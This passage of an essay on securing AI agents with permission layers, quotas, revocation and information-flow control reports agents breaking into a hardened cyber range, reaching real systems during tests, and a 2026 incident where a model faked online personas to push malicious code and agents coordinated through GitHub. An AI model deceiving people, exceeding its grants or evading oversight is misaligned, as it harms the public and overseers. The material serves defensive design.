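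If Rosa's shop ran the layer in one partition and the agent's software in another, the integrity proof would rule out the agent overwriting the layer's code or its table of grants. The information-flow proof would rule out the agent reading the layer's payment keys through the kernel. The agent could still send requests to the layer, because the policy would have to permit that.

The developers state the assumptions behind both proofs. The 2013 proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code are correct. It also requires a particular kernel configuration, which Murray and colleagues specify, and NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where they worked, limited the result to systems with a single processor core. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct on supported hardware, because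 an automatic tool now verifies the compiled program. Timing remains outside the proof, so a program might still learn a secret from how long an operation takes. The same page says that information-flow proofs in general "can never be absolute".

A real agent deployment depends on much more than its kernel, and nobody has proofs for most of the rest. Ke's runtime has only about 5,700 lines of code, fewer than seL4, but it needs a full Unix-like operating system, a shell, and whatever programs the shell starts. Uppala's proxy needs a web framework, a database and a trustworthy issuer of login tokens. Lee and Lee's system relies on the software that connects the two companies, an approval service, a registry of terms, a gateway for tool calls and a human approver with limited attention.

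The seL4 proofs also cover only memory and other objects that the kernel manages, not facts such as which region an order belongs to. If Rosa's shop moved its layer onto seL4, the permission function for refunds could be just as wrong as before. Verification could realistically be extended to that code, because the core of a layer that compares needs with grants is small. But the layer also depends on the refund service and the mail server, which are much larger.

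### When the agent attacks the layer

The proof covers every possible sequence of calls an agent could make, but it assumes that none of them can change the layer itself. A very capable agent might find a bug in the layer's software and exploit it through a permitted call, then change its own grants or bypass the check. The proof is of little use if such a call is possible.

Recent tests make this a practical concern. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses simulated company networks to measure how well models can attack computers. The hardest, Zero Energy, has strong security controls, and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew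 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The models' goal was administrative control of the company's research systems. An administrator can rewrite other people's permissions, so an agent's attack on the layer would have a similar goal. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, far less than the $80,000 in refundable orders in Rosa's region.

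Zorz lists several test conditions that favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. The network had automated protection on its computers but no people or AI systems responding to alarms. One of Windows' stronger security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. However, AISI noted that a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

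AISI's result also confirms Anderson's warning about test teams. An evaluator who had only GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen every attack fail and might have called the network secure, even though it already had flaws that let a later model break in on every attempt.

The problem has also occurred outside simulations. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation that was meant to keep them off the open internet reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, and that most of these cases involved basic methods. Carelessness in setting up a boundary may therefore matter more than sophisticated new attacks.

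Defenders can reply that Zero Energy is a poor comparison because it consists of large, unverified commercial systems, which have always contained exploitable mistakes. A layer can be thousands of times smaller than a company network. If a proof rules out forbidden writes in the layer's kernel, even a more intelligent agent can't find one there. Isolating the agent also helps. The models in AISI's test started with a computer equipped for security testing and a connection to the network they were attacking. Rosa's agent needs neither a shell nor general network access. If its only outside connection carries four kinds of structured request to the layer, it has far less to attack.

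This reply is right about the verified part, and that is a good reason to build layers this way. But a capable attacker will target whatever the proof assumes. AISI's router was misconfigured even though the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review the network's security design, and the seL4 proofs also depend on correct configuration. Isolation is limited too, because an agent that answers customers must be able to send mail, and each request it sends reaches a large, unverified program behind the layer. Rosa could reduce this exposure by having the layer accept only simple, fixed formats, but she can't eliminate it and still have a useful agent.

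So the guarantee depends more on the model than the proof alone suggests. While complete mediation holds, the agent's ability doesn't affect which calls can run. But the chance that mediation fails does depend on it, so a layer that was adequate for last year's agent may not be adequate for this year's. OpenAI's highest cyber rating, Critical, covers models that can plan and carry out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that rating. Against an agent that capable, a permission check offers very little protection if it runs on the same computer and under the same account as the agent's shell.

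## Quotas and revocation

A permission doesn't limit how often the agent uses it. Even if nothing can bypass the layer, Rosa's agent can refund every northern order in one afternoon, because the hundredth refund needs the same permission as the first. Kernels have the same problem with memory and processor time, because a program may be permitted to use memory that other programs also need.

An exokernel protects physical resources that several programs share. It also has to decide how much of each resource a program gets, and it needs a way to take resources back.

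### How an exokernel allocates resources

In most systems of the 1990s, the kernel chose which page of memory a program got. Engler and colleagues wanted programs to take part in every such decision. On an exokernel, a program can read the kernel's list of free pages and request a particular physical page by its number. On some machines, that number determines which pages compete for the same place in the processor's cache, so a program that chooses well runs faster.

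The kernel still decides whether to grant the request. Engler and colleagues accepted that an exokernel, like any other kernel, needs a policy for conflicts between programs, including which programs matter most and what share each one gets. The kernel can enforce quotas (upper limits) or reservations (guaranteed minimums) by choosing whose requests to grant and whose resources to take.

The architecture leaves that policy to the designer, including the choice of which resources to ration. The MIT prototype divided processor time into slices of about 16 milliseconds. For outgoing network traffic, the 1995 paper describes only copying each message into a transmit buffer, with no bandwidth guaranteed to any program. A program that sent messages constantly could therefore slow down other programs without touching anything they owned. Somebody at Rosa's shop likewise has to decide whether to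 ration refunds, emails or both, and set the limits.

### How an exokernel takes them back

Traditional systems usually take memory away without telling the program. This is quick, but the program can't influence which page it loses and doesn't learn that memory is scarce. An exokernel makes the process visible for most resources:

1. The kernel asks the program to return a page. A well-organised library operating system keeps a list of its pages, picks one it can spare, writes the contents to disk and frees the page.
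2. If the program doesn't respond satisfactorily, the kernel can turn the request into an order with a deadline, such as 50 microseconds.
3. If the program misses the deadline, the kernel follows an abort protocol. It breaks all secure bindings to the resource by force, records the loss in a list called the repossession vector, and notifies the program so that it can correct its own tables.

Engler and colleagues considered killing any program that missed the deadline, but rejected this because they believed most programmers have great difficulty reasoning about hard time limits, so a non-malicious program might well miss one. They also made seizure less disruptive. A program can name disk blocks in advance where the kernel should save the contents of a page it takes. The kernel can also guarantee each program a few pages, perhaps five to ten, that it won't normally seize, so that the program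 keeps the data it needs to run.

To break a binding, the kernel must change the entry in the table of owners. It must also clear the processor's store of recently used address translations and any queued device transfers to or from the page. Otherwise the old owner could still reach a page that now belongs to another program.

Asking a program to give up memory works well because the program can best choose which page to spare. Advance notice also works for an agent that is running out of budget. If the layer tells Rosa's agent that it has three calls left, the agent can use them to update the log and tell the customer that Rosa will follow up. But if Rosa suspects that a stranger controls the agent, a warning would give the stranger time to use the agent's permissions, so the layer should cancel them before notifying the agent.

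### Budgets and grants that run out

The budget check in Zhang's Agent libOS tracks tool calls, model calls, bytes read and written, processor time and several other quantities. Before a model call, the runtime reserves one call and the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that the call could use. Afterwards, it adjusts the reservation to match actual use.

Reserving quota in advance matters when calls run in parallel. Suppose the limit is 40 refunds, the agent has made 39, and two more requests arrive together. If the layer only checks the counter before sending each request, it approves both and the total reaches 41. If the layer reserves the last refund before sending the first request, the quota is already full when it checks the second.

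Spending is harder to count. Agent libOS counts a model call and its automatic retries as one call, and Zhang says the counters don't represent the provider's bill. An organization that wants to cap its agent's computing costs would need a spending limit at the provider, or a layer that has the prices and records every retry.

A capability in Agent libOS can also carry an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. When a person approves an action for one use only, the runtime uses a separate single-use grant and checks the exact arguments again before the action runs. Rosa could use this for exceptions. If a colleague asks her to handle southern order 9020, and she has the right to pass that permission on, she can give the agent a grant for one refund on that order, expiring at 5 p.m. It lapses without anyone having to revoke it, so a stranger who takes over the agent the next morning can't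 use it.

When Agent libOS copies an agent from a saved state, it removes all grants with a limited number of uses from the copy. Otherwise, an agent could exceed those limits by copying itself.

### Forty refunds a day

Suppose the shop allows Rosa's agent 40 refunds a day. To enforce this limit, the layer must also count the refunds already made that day. The limit is still a safety property, because any breach happens at a definite point, the 41st refund.

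Let r be the number of refunds that have run today. The layer runs a refund only if the agent has permission and r < 40, and it adds one to r in the same step. Since r starts at 0 and no step can take it past 40, the limit holds whatever the agent intends.

If the shop's daily limit of 40 refunds resets at midnight, the agent can make 40 refunds at 11:55 p.m. and another 40 at 12:05 a.m. Counting the refunds made in the past 24 hours prevents this.

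The quota limits the number of refunds but not their size, so a thief would choose the largest orders. If the most expensive northern order cost $400, the shop could lose up to $16,000 a day, unless another rule limits the amount of each refund. At that rate, refunding all $80,000 of northern orders would take at least five days instead of one afternoon. The quota is most useful if somebody reviews the refunds every day, since a shop that checks once a month could still lose the full $80,000.

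A quota also has drawbacks. On a day when 55 customers have valid claims, 15 of them must wait or get their refunds from Rosa herself. The quota limits the agent's refunds without reserving any for the customers who deserve them, so a stranger who can't profit from refunds could still use up all 40 by nine in the morning, just to cause trouble.

### When agents create agents

A quota on each agent doesn't limit the total for a group of agents that can grow. Suppose Rosa's agent starts nine helpers to handle a busy inbox. If each of the ten agents has its own quota of 40 refunds, together they can make 400. Agent libOS doesn't let a child agent have wider permissions than its parent, but that rule doesn't prevent this, because each helper needs only the parent's own permission to refund northern orders. If the helpers can start helpers of their own, or the parent can close one helper and start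 another with a fresh counter, the quotas set no limit on the total.

Copying a permission doesn't allow any additional calls, but copying a quota doubles the number of calls allowed.

Zhang deals with this by charging each use to the agent that made it and to all its ancestors. Suppose the parent has a quota of 40 refunds and each of two children has 25. The first child makes 25 refunds and the second makes 15, which brings the parent's counter to 40. The layer then refuses the second child's next request, even though that child has used only 15 of its 25. The total can't pass 40, however many descendants the parent has.

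This method works only if the layer can track which agent started which. If Rosa's agent could start a helper through an outside service, the helper might be recorded as an unrelated agent with its own quota. The shop can avoid this problem by counting refunds at the refund service and limiting the northern total to 40 a day, whoever requests them. One runaway agent could then use up the refunds Rosa needs for her customers, so the shop would probably want to reserve some for her. Reserving them is the kind of allocation policy that the exokernel's designers left to each installation.

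### Calls made before a halt takes effect

If Rosa notices something wrong and orders a halt, the agent may keep working for a while. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains the delay. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job is marked as stopped and, if so, refuses the request. But the check goes through a cache of recent answers, so a stopped job can continue for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

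Secure bindings have the same weakness, because a revoked permission keeps working until the kernel breaks the binding.

The number of calls that get through is the rate multiplied by the delay. If Rosa's agent makes 5 calls a second and the halt takes 35 seconds, it makes

5 × 35 = 175 calls

after the order. OpenAI's figure is for model output in its own research jobs, so applying it to a shop agent's tool calls is only an illustration. With the quota in force, at most 40 of the 175 calls could be refunds, but all of them could be mails. A limit of one call a second would reduce the number to 35. A layer that looks up the current grants at every call, without a cache, could refuse new calls almost immediately.

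The calculation also covers only the time after somebody gives the order. If Rosa takes ten minutes to notice the problem, the agent has already made 3,000 calls, so a faster alarm would help her more than a faster switch.

A script that the agent launched can keep sending requests after Rosa stops the model. To block those requests, she also needs to cancel the agent's grants in the permission-checking layer.

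According to 凤凰网, Control Room also blocks model output if it fails or if someone shuts it down or tampers with it. The software then refuses all requests from the affected jobs by default. A permission-checking layer should do the same. Customers would then have to wait for refunds when it breaks down, but an attacker would gain nothing by crashing it.

### What revocation cannot settle

Revocation only affects later calls. If the agent has already mailed the contents of Rosa's inbox to a stranger, cancelling its permission to send mail doesn't bring the message back. If its permission to read is cancelled, what it has already read stays in the conversation that the harness sends to the model. Restoring an agent from a saved state in Agent libOS doesn't undo its effects on the outside world either. Some services can delay or reverse an action, but that is separate from revoking a permission.

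A crash can leave it unclear whether there is anything to reverse. Suppose the agent emails the warehouse to ask for a replacement kettle, and the layer's computer crashes after passing the message to the mail server but before receiving the server's reply. When the computer restarts, the layer has no record of whether the message went out. The customer may get two kettles if the layer sends the message again, or none if it doesn't.

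Zhang handles this by having the runtime write down each intended call, and reserve the budget for it, before sending anything. After a crash, the record shows how much the runtime can know:

| Record after the crash | What happened outside | What the runtime does |
|---|---|---|
| No intended call | Nothing | Nothing |
| Intended call, certainly not sent | Nothing | Drops the call and releases what it reserved |
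| Intended call, possibly sent | Unknown | Marks the outcome unknown and does not blindly repeat the call |

In this scheme, a missing reply, a timeout or a crash never counts as evidence that a call failed. The runtime can resolve an unknown outcome only if the service offers proof of what happened, such as a receipt the runtime can look up. Without that proof, the runtime doesn't continue the task automatically, and it can flag the task for a person. Repeating a request to Rosa's refund service does no harm because the service won't refund the same order twice, but a mail server usually has no such rule.

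The layer also needs a rule for whether a refund with an unknown outcome counts toward the 40. If it didn't count refunds interrupted by a crash, the agent could exceed the quota whenever one of them had in fact gone through. When the outcome is uncertain, Agent libOS treats a limited-use grant as used, and counts the full reserved amount against the budget if it has no better measurement. Under the same rule, Rosa's agent would stay within 40 refunds a day, though after a crash it might complete only 39.

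## Effects an agent causes through other people and programs

Grants and quotas limit the agent's own calls, but not what people and other programs do in response. Suppose the shop keeps its prices in a file that Rosa's colleague Oskar has permission to edit but her agent does not. The hijacked agent emails Oskar from Rosa's address, saying the $40 kettle should sell for $4 until Friday, and he changes the price. The attacker then orders 50 kettles. The layer checked one call, an ordinary email from Rosa's account that the agent had permission to send.

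### Permission and authority

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis on combining programs that may not trust each other, distinguished permission from authority. A principal's permissions cover what it may do directly. Its authority is everything it can bring about, including through others. In Miller's example, Bob has no permission to write to a computer's password file, but he has the authority to do so if three conditions hold:

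- Bob has permission to talk to Alice;
- Alice has permission to write to the file;
- Alice chooses to write whatever Bob asks her to.

An access matrix can record the first two conditions. The third is a fact about Alice's behaviour, which no table of permissions contains.

Nobody can calculate a principal's exact authority in practice, because it depends on what every program along the way will do. Miller therefore worked with upper bounds. Let EA be the authority that a principal will really have. Let TA be a bound that uses only the arrangement of permissions, and BA a bound that also uses what is known about some of the programs' behaviour. Then

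EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

If an effect is missing from either bound, the principal can't cause it by any route that follows the system's rules. For Rosa's agent and the price list, the answer depends on which calculation she does:

| Calculation | What Rosa considers | Can the agent change a price? |
|---|---|---|
| Current permissions | The agent's row of the matrix | No |
| TA | Who can edit the file, and who can contact them | Maybe |
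| BA | Also that Oskar, the only editor, always phones Rosa before changing a price | Not without Rosa's agreement |

Miller called decisions based on permissions alone unsafe because they miss indirect access. TA includes indirect access, but it is close to useless in an office. The agent can mail anyone, so the bound includes everything that anyone with an email address can do. BA gives a better answer, but it depends on Oskar making the phone call, which he might skip on a busy day. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later defined these bounds formally for a small programming language, but the definitions don't help much in predicting whether Oskar will make the call.

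A program's behaviour can also reduce authority. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro complained that security researchers had for 30 years analysed only arrangements of permissions, which amounts to assuming that every program is hostile. Researchers had therefore "proven" some policies impossible that programmers were already enforcing with small trusted programs. Rosa's shop could write such a program for prices. It would accept a new price from the agent only if it was within 5% of the official list price. The agent would have permission to call this program but could never use it to set a kettle's price to $4.

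### The confused deputy

A program can also accidentally let others use its permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the standard example, which took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, where it kept a file of statistics about which language features people used. To let it write the statistics, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX.

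A customer could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer learned the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX, and supplied that name. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked the compiler's permission. Hardy noted that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler ran on behalf of both the customer and the company, and had no way to indicate which of them it was opening a file for. Hardy called its two sets of permissions "authorities", a narrower use of the word than Miller's.

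The obvious fixes didn't work well. The compiler could have refused to write to any file in SYSX, but some customers might have good reason to write there. It could have refused the billing file by name, but SYSX had other sensitive files and would get more. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two sets of permissions to use, but some applications soon needed more than two, and some permissions had nothing to do with files.

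A tool server can have the same defect. Suppose Rosa's shop runs a server that offers tools to the agents of several departments and uses a single login with permission to write to all the shop's files. One tool saves a report on returned goods under a file name that the agent supplies. Rosa's agent, which has permission to request the report, enters the name of the price list, and the server overwrites the price list with the report.

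The layer could prevent this if its permission function for the tool included the destination file in need(c). But whoever wrote the function may have assumed the tool only reads, and the file system can't catch the mistake because it checks only the server's login. Any field that names a resource could let the agent use the server's permissions in this way.

### Passing the permission with the request

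Hardy's remedy was the capability, which combines a file's name with permission to use the file. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. The compiler would then never have to look up a bare name with its own permissions, and a customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the debugging output there.

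Miller and Shapiro illustrated the difference with two UNIX commands that both copy a file:

- "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two names. The program has to open the files itself, so it needs permission for any file the user might name.
- "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt" makes the shell open both files first and hand them to the program already open. The program needs no other access to the file system.

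On ordinary systems, cat still runs with all of the user's permissions, but it would work without them.

For the shop's report tool, the agent would pass a capability for a file in /support along with its request, and the server would write only through that capability. The server must also stop using its broad login for this job. Hardy warned that systems that merely added capabilities to their older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both.

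This removes any doubt about whose permission the server is using, but it doesn't help when the agent asks for the wrong thing. Suppose hidden text in a message leads Rosa's agent to conclude that the buyer of northern order 4418 wants a refund. The agent passes a valid capability for order 4418, and the refund service uses exactly the permission the agent chose. This attack would not have worked on Hardy's compiler, because it never treated a customer's source code as instructions from Tymshare.

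Capabilities can still limit the damage if the agent holds few of them at a time. If each customer's message went to a new agent with a capability for only that customer's order, hidden text in the message could cause a refund of that order but no other.

### Delegation between agents

An agent can delegate by giving another agent a permission or by asking the other agent to use permissions it already has. The layer can control the granting of permissions because it keeps the permission records. For example, Zhang's rule is that a child agent's permissions are never wider than its parent's. A request to use existing permissions, however, looks like an ordinary message.

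Suppose the shop also has a purchasing agent that is allowed to pay suppliers. The support agent tells it that customers are waiting for replacement kettles and asks it to order 200 from a supplier at a certain address. The purchasing agent isn't a child of the support agent, so the rule about children doesn't apply. It places the order using its own permissions, and the layer allows it.

Under Hardy's remedy, the purchasing agent would use only the permissions that come with a request. The support agent has no permission to pay anyone, so the purchasing agent could not buy anything for it. That is secure, but the shop has a purchasing agent so that other agents can request purchases without being able to pay for them. The purchasing agent must therefore use its own permissions on behalf of others, and it needs rules about which requests to accept. A fixed rule could cap the order at 20 kettles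 or allow only known suppliers, but it is much harder to check whether customers are really waiting for kettles.

Another option is to prevent contact. In Miller's model of a capability system, one existing program can gain access to another only if a third party with access to both introduces them. Two groups with no link between them therefore stay separate, whatever their members do. The shop could keep the support and purchasing agents apart this way, but the separation ends as soon as both can read the same folder or mail the same person.

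### Can anyone predict how permissions spread?

Rosa left the copy flag off her agent's permissions, so the agent can't pass them on. Where principals can pass permissions on, someone has to work out who might end up with them. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed that no general method exists for working this out.

Harrison and colleagues described a protection system as an access matrix with a finite list of commands for changing it. Each command checks that certain permissions are present and then performs a fixed series of operations, each of which adds or deletes a permission, or creates or destroys a principal or an object. A typical command lets the owner of a file give someone else permission to read it. They called a system "safe" if no sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can put a particular permission in a cell that didn't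 have it. This meaning is unrelated to Schneider's safety properties.

Their proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A chain of principals, each owning the next, represents the tape. Each principal stands for one cell, and its permissions over itself record the symbol in that cell. One extra permission marks the machine's position and current state. Each step of the machine is one command, and when the machine runs past the end of the chain, a command creates another principal. A certain permission appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can tell for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so none can tell for every protection system whether it is safe.

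More restricted systems escape this result:

| Restriction | Can an algorithm decide safety? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | |
| Each command performs only one operation | Yes | Polynomial time for any one system; NP-complete when the commands are part of the problem |
| No command creates anything | Yes | Complete for polynomial space, so probably exponential time |

Harrison and colleagues considered the one-operation case unrealistic, since creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li later found and fixed an error in the proof for that case, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. The error did not affect the undecidability theorem.

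Practical designs can do much better. Also in 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which the question can be decided in time proportional to the system's size, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, part of a computer security textbook. Miller and Shapiro, who knew of at least three systems with decidable safety, complained that people often misread the 1976 theorem as ruling out all such systems.

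Harrison and colleagues suggested leaving out of the analysis anyone who could pass on a permission but whom the owner trusts not to. If we leave out Rosa and her shop's administrator, the case is easy because no remaining command can give the agent a new permission for any of the shop's existing resources. But this analysis covers only permissions, and the agent can still mail the administrator to ask for wider access.

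### Permissions that several agents hold together

A company with many agents also needs to know what they could do together. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argued that reviewing permissions one at a time misses two dangers. An agent that cannot open sensitive data may be able to approve someone else's access to it, and an agent may influence others that have permissions it lacks.

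Parisel's method draws a graph with an arrow from agent U to agent V if two conditions hold. First, U must be able to write to something V can read, or the two must be able to exchange messages. A message channel counts in both directions, even if it exists only to hand out tasks, because the reply can carry an injection back. Second, the permissions involved must reach far enough across the organisation.

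The measure of reach starts from a tree of the company's resources. Two different resources whose nearest common ancestor is D levels below the top are at distance

2^−(2D+1),

multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. In Rosa's shop, with departments one level below the top, resources in different departments have D = 0 and are at least 1/2 apart. Resources in the same department have D = 1, so their distance is 1/8 before the sensitivity factor and at most 1/4 after it.

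Suppose the support agent writes to /support, and a pricing agent reads both that folder and the price list, which it can also edit. When one agent writes where another reads, the reach is the largest distance between anything the first agent writes and anything the second reads. Here it is at least 1/2. If the shop's threshold is 0.4, that is enough to add an arrow between the two agents to the graph. The support agent's "effective autonomy" then includes everything the pricing agent may do, and a reviewer can see that a note in a support folder might change a price.

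Parisel presents the graph as a way to find risky combinations, and an arrow doesn't prove that any influence takes place. Nor does a missing arrow prove safety, since two agents that work only within the support department never reach the threshold of 0.4, though one could easily mislead the other. With a threshold of zero, every meeting produces an arrow, and the graph is close to Miller's TA for a company staffed only by agents, which leaves out Oskar.

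### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to achieve their goals through real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 were part of a single sustained effort by one agent.

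No agent escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment in which AISI ran the tests. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time.

In the most serious case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project that had no connection to the test. The agent couldn't change the project's code itself, but a maintainer could, so it invented several people online and used them to press the maintainer to approve its change. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

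One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found its instructions and reused the accounts it had left behind. A review of each agent's permissions would probably not have revealed this connection, because the agents shared information through a public website.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It gave several causes:

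- The agents kept looking for a way to complete the task, and deceiving people was one of the ways they found.
- The task was hard, and in some runs mistaken instructions implied that no permitted solution existed.
- Internet access was open, and nobody had built monitoring to watch the test as it ran.
- Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people.

Agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistaken instructions can't be the whole explanation. AISI cautioned that it had seen a small number of events under unusual conditions, and couldn't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also didn't know when the agents understood that their actions were real.

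Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later addressed that last uncertainty in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Tests of other companies' models gave similar but weaker results.

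Both Anthropic and AISI found much less of this behaviour in newer models, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognised the test. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, which seems right under either explanation.

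### Was the grant simply too wide?

AISI gave its agents access to the whole internet, so a defender of permission checks can argue that the incident is weak evidence against such checks. For this incident, that argument is largely correct. Agents limited to a list of approved download sites couldn't have opened accounts or written to the maintainer. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and it has since required staff to justify internet access each time.

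A narrower grant would still have made the evaluation less realistic. AISI allowed the access so that agents could download tools, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it wanted to give them what a real attacker would have. An agent limited to a fixed set of tools may fail because it lacks one that any attacker could quickly download, and AISI would then report the model as less dangerous than it is. AISI can install more tools in advance or build copies of public sites, but this takes work, and it has to guess what the agent will need. After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened network access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluations. This disruption seems minor compared with the harm of malicious code in a public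 project.

It is harder to notice in advance that a grant is too wide. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier models, and admitted that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Newer agents could do more with the same permission, including inventing people and arguing with a maintainer. A list of their permissions would not have shown this growth in their authority.

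Rosa can't narrow her agent's permissions as much, because most of its job is writing to people. She could let it email only customers who have written first. That would stop it from emailing Oskar about the $4 kettle, but also from asking the warehouse for replacements. The agent could still email a customer from Rosa's address and tell him to send his next payment to the stranger's account.

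## Moving information between permitted places

An email can do harm through what it contains, even if nobody acts on it. Suppose Rosa's mailbox holds a confidential message from the shop's solicitor about a plan to sell the business. The hijacked agent reads the message and mails the text to the stranger. The first call needs permission to read Rosa's mail, and the second needs permission to send from her address. The agent has both permissions, so the layer allows both calls.

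No list of permissions on single resources can forbid this pair of calls while still allowing each call on its own. The layer decides each call separately, so if P contains the read and the send, P* contains the read followed by the send. Rosa can only prevent the pair by removing one of the two permissions. If she moves the solicitor's mail to an account the agent can't read, the agent can't help her with that mail. If she removes the permission to send, it can't apologise for the kettle. Letting the agent send only to people who have written first doesn't help either, because the stranger has written.

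Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file would stop the leak, but it would also stop most of the agent's work, because the agent has to read a complaint before answering it. Rosa wants to keep the solicitor's news out of messages to strangers, whatever the order of the calls. That is a rule about information flow, the movement of data, or of facts inferred from it, from one place to another.

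### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer can use someone else's program without letting it pass the customer's data to the program's owner. The customer has to let the program read the data because it needs them to do its job. Lampson noted that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong results, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

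He sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

- storage, such as a file that the program writes and its owner reads later;
- legitimate channels, such as the bill for the program's services, which can encode data in its amount;
- covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the speed of the computer.

Some leaks are hard to spot. On a system that doesn't let one program read a file while another writes to it, a program with permission only to read can still send a signal by opening and closing the file in a pattern. The program's owner detects the pattern by trying to write to the file.

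Total isolation would prevent leaks, but Lampson considered it impractical. His weaker rule lets a confined program call another program only if that program is trusted or also confined. For Rosa's agent, the rule extends to people, so sending the solicitor's news to Oskar is safe only if Oskar won't forward it.

### Why one trace is not enough

Suppose the agent reads the solicitor's message and then tells a customer that her refund will arrive on Friday. The trace doesn't show whether this leaks anything. If the agent would have written "Friday" whatever the solicitor had said, the customer learns nothing about the sale. If it writes "Friday" when the sale is going ahead and "Thursday" when it isn't, a customer who knows the code learns the secret. Telling these cases apart requires comparing this run with one in which the solicitor's message was different.

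*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of such rules. An ordinary rule about traces is a set of acceptable traces, and a system obeys it if every trace the system can produce is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each described by all the traces it can produce, so whether one trace is acceptable can depend on which others are possible. Access control is an ordinary rule about traces, but all the information-flow policies the paper examines are hyperproperties.

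One of them applies to a system with the set of traces T:

∀t, t′ ∈ T: t[0] =ᴸ t′[0] ⇒ t ≈ᴸ t′.

Here t[0] is a trace's starting state, =ᴸ means that an outsider can't tell two states apart, and ≈ᴸ means the same for two traces. If two runs differ at the start only in what the solicitor wrote, the stranger must see the same thing in both. A violation consists of a pair of traces, and a monitor watching a single run sees only one of them.

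Removing some of a system's possible executions can't make it violate access control, but it can make the system leak information. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that arbitrarily outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If someone removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret.

*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys algorithms that researchers have since developed for monitoring hyperproperties. But the layer must decide whether to allow a message before sending it, using only information from the current run.

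### Labels on data

A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that it can check on a single trace. It attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the label to anything derived from that data, and blocks the result from being sent to anyone the label excludes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, reports that recent defences increasingly use this approach.

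Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use sets of permitted readers as labels. If data come from two sources, only people who may read both sources may read the result:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Rosa's shop could use the sender and recipients of each email as its permitted readers:

| What the agent has read | Who may read it |
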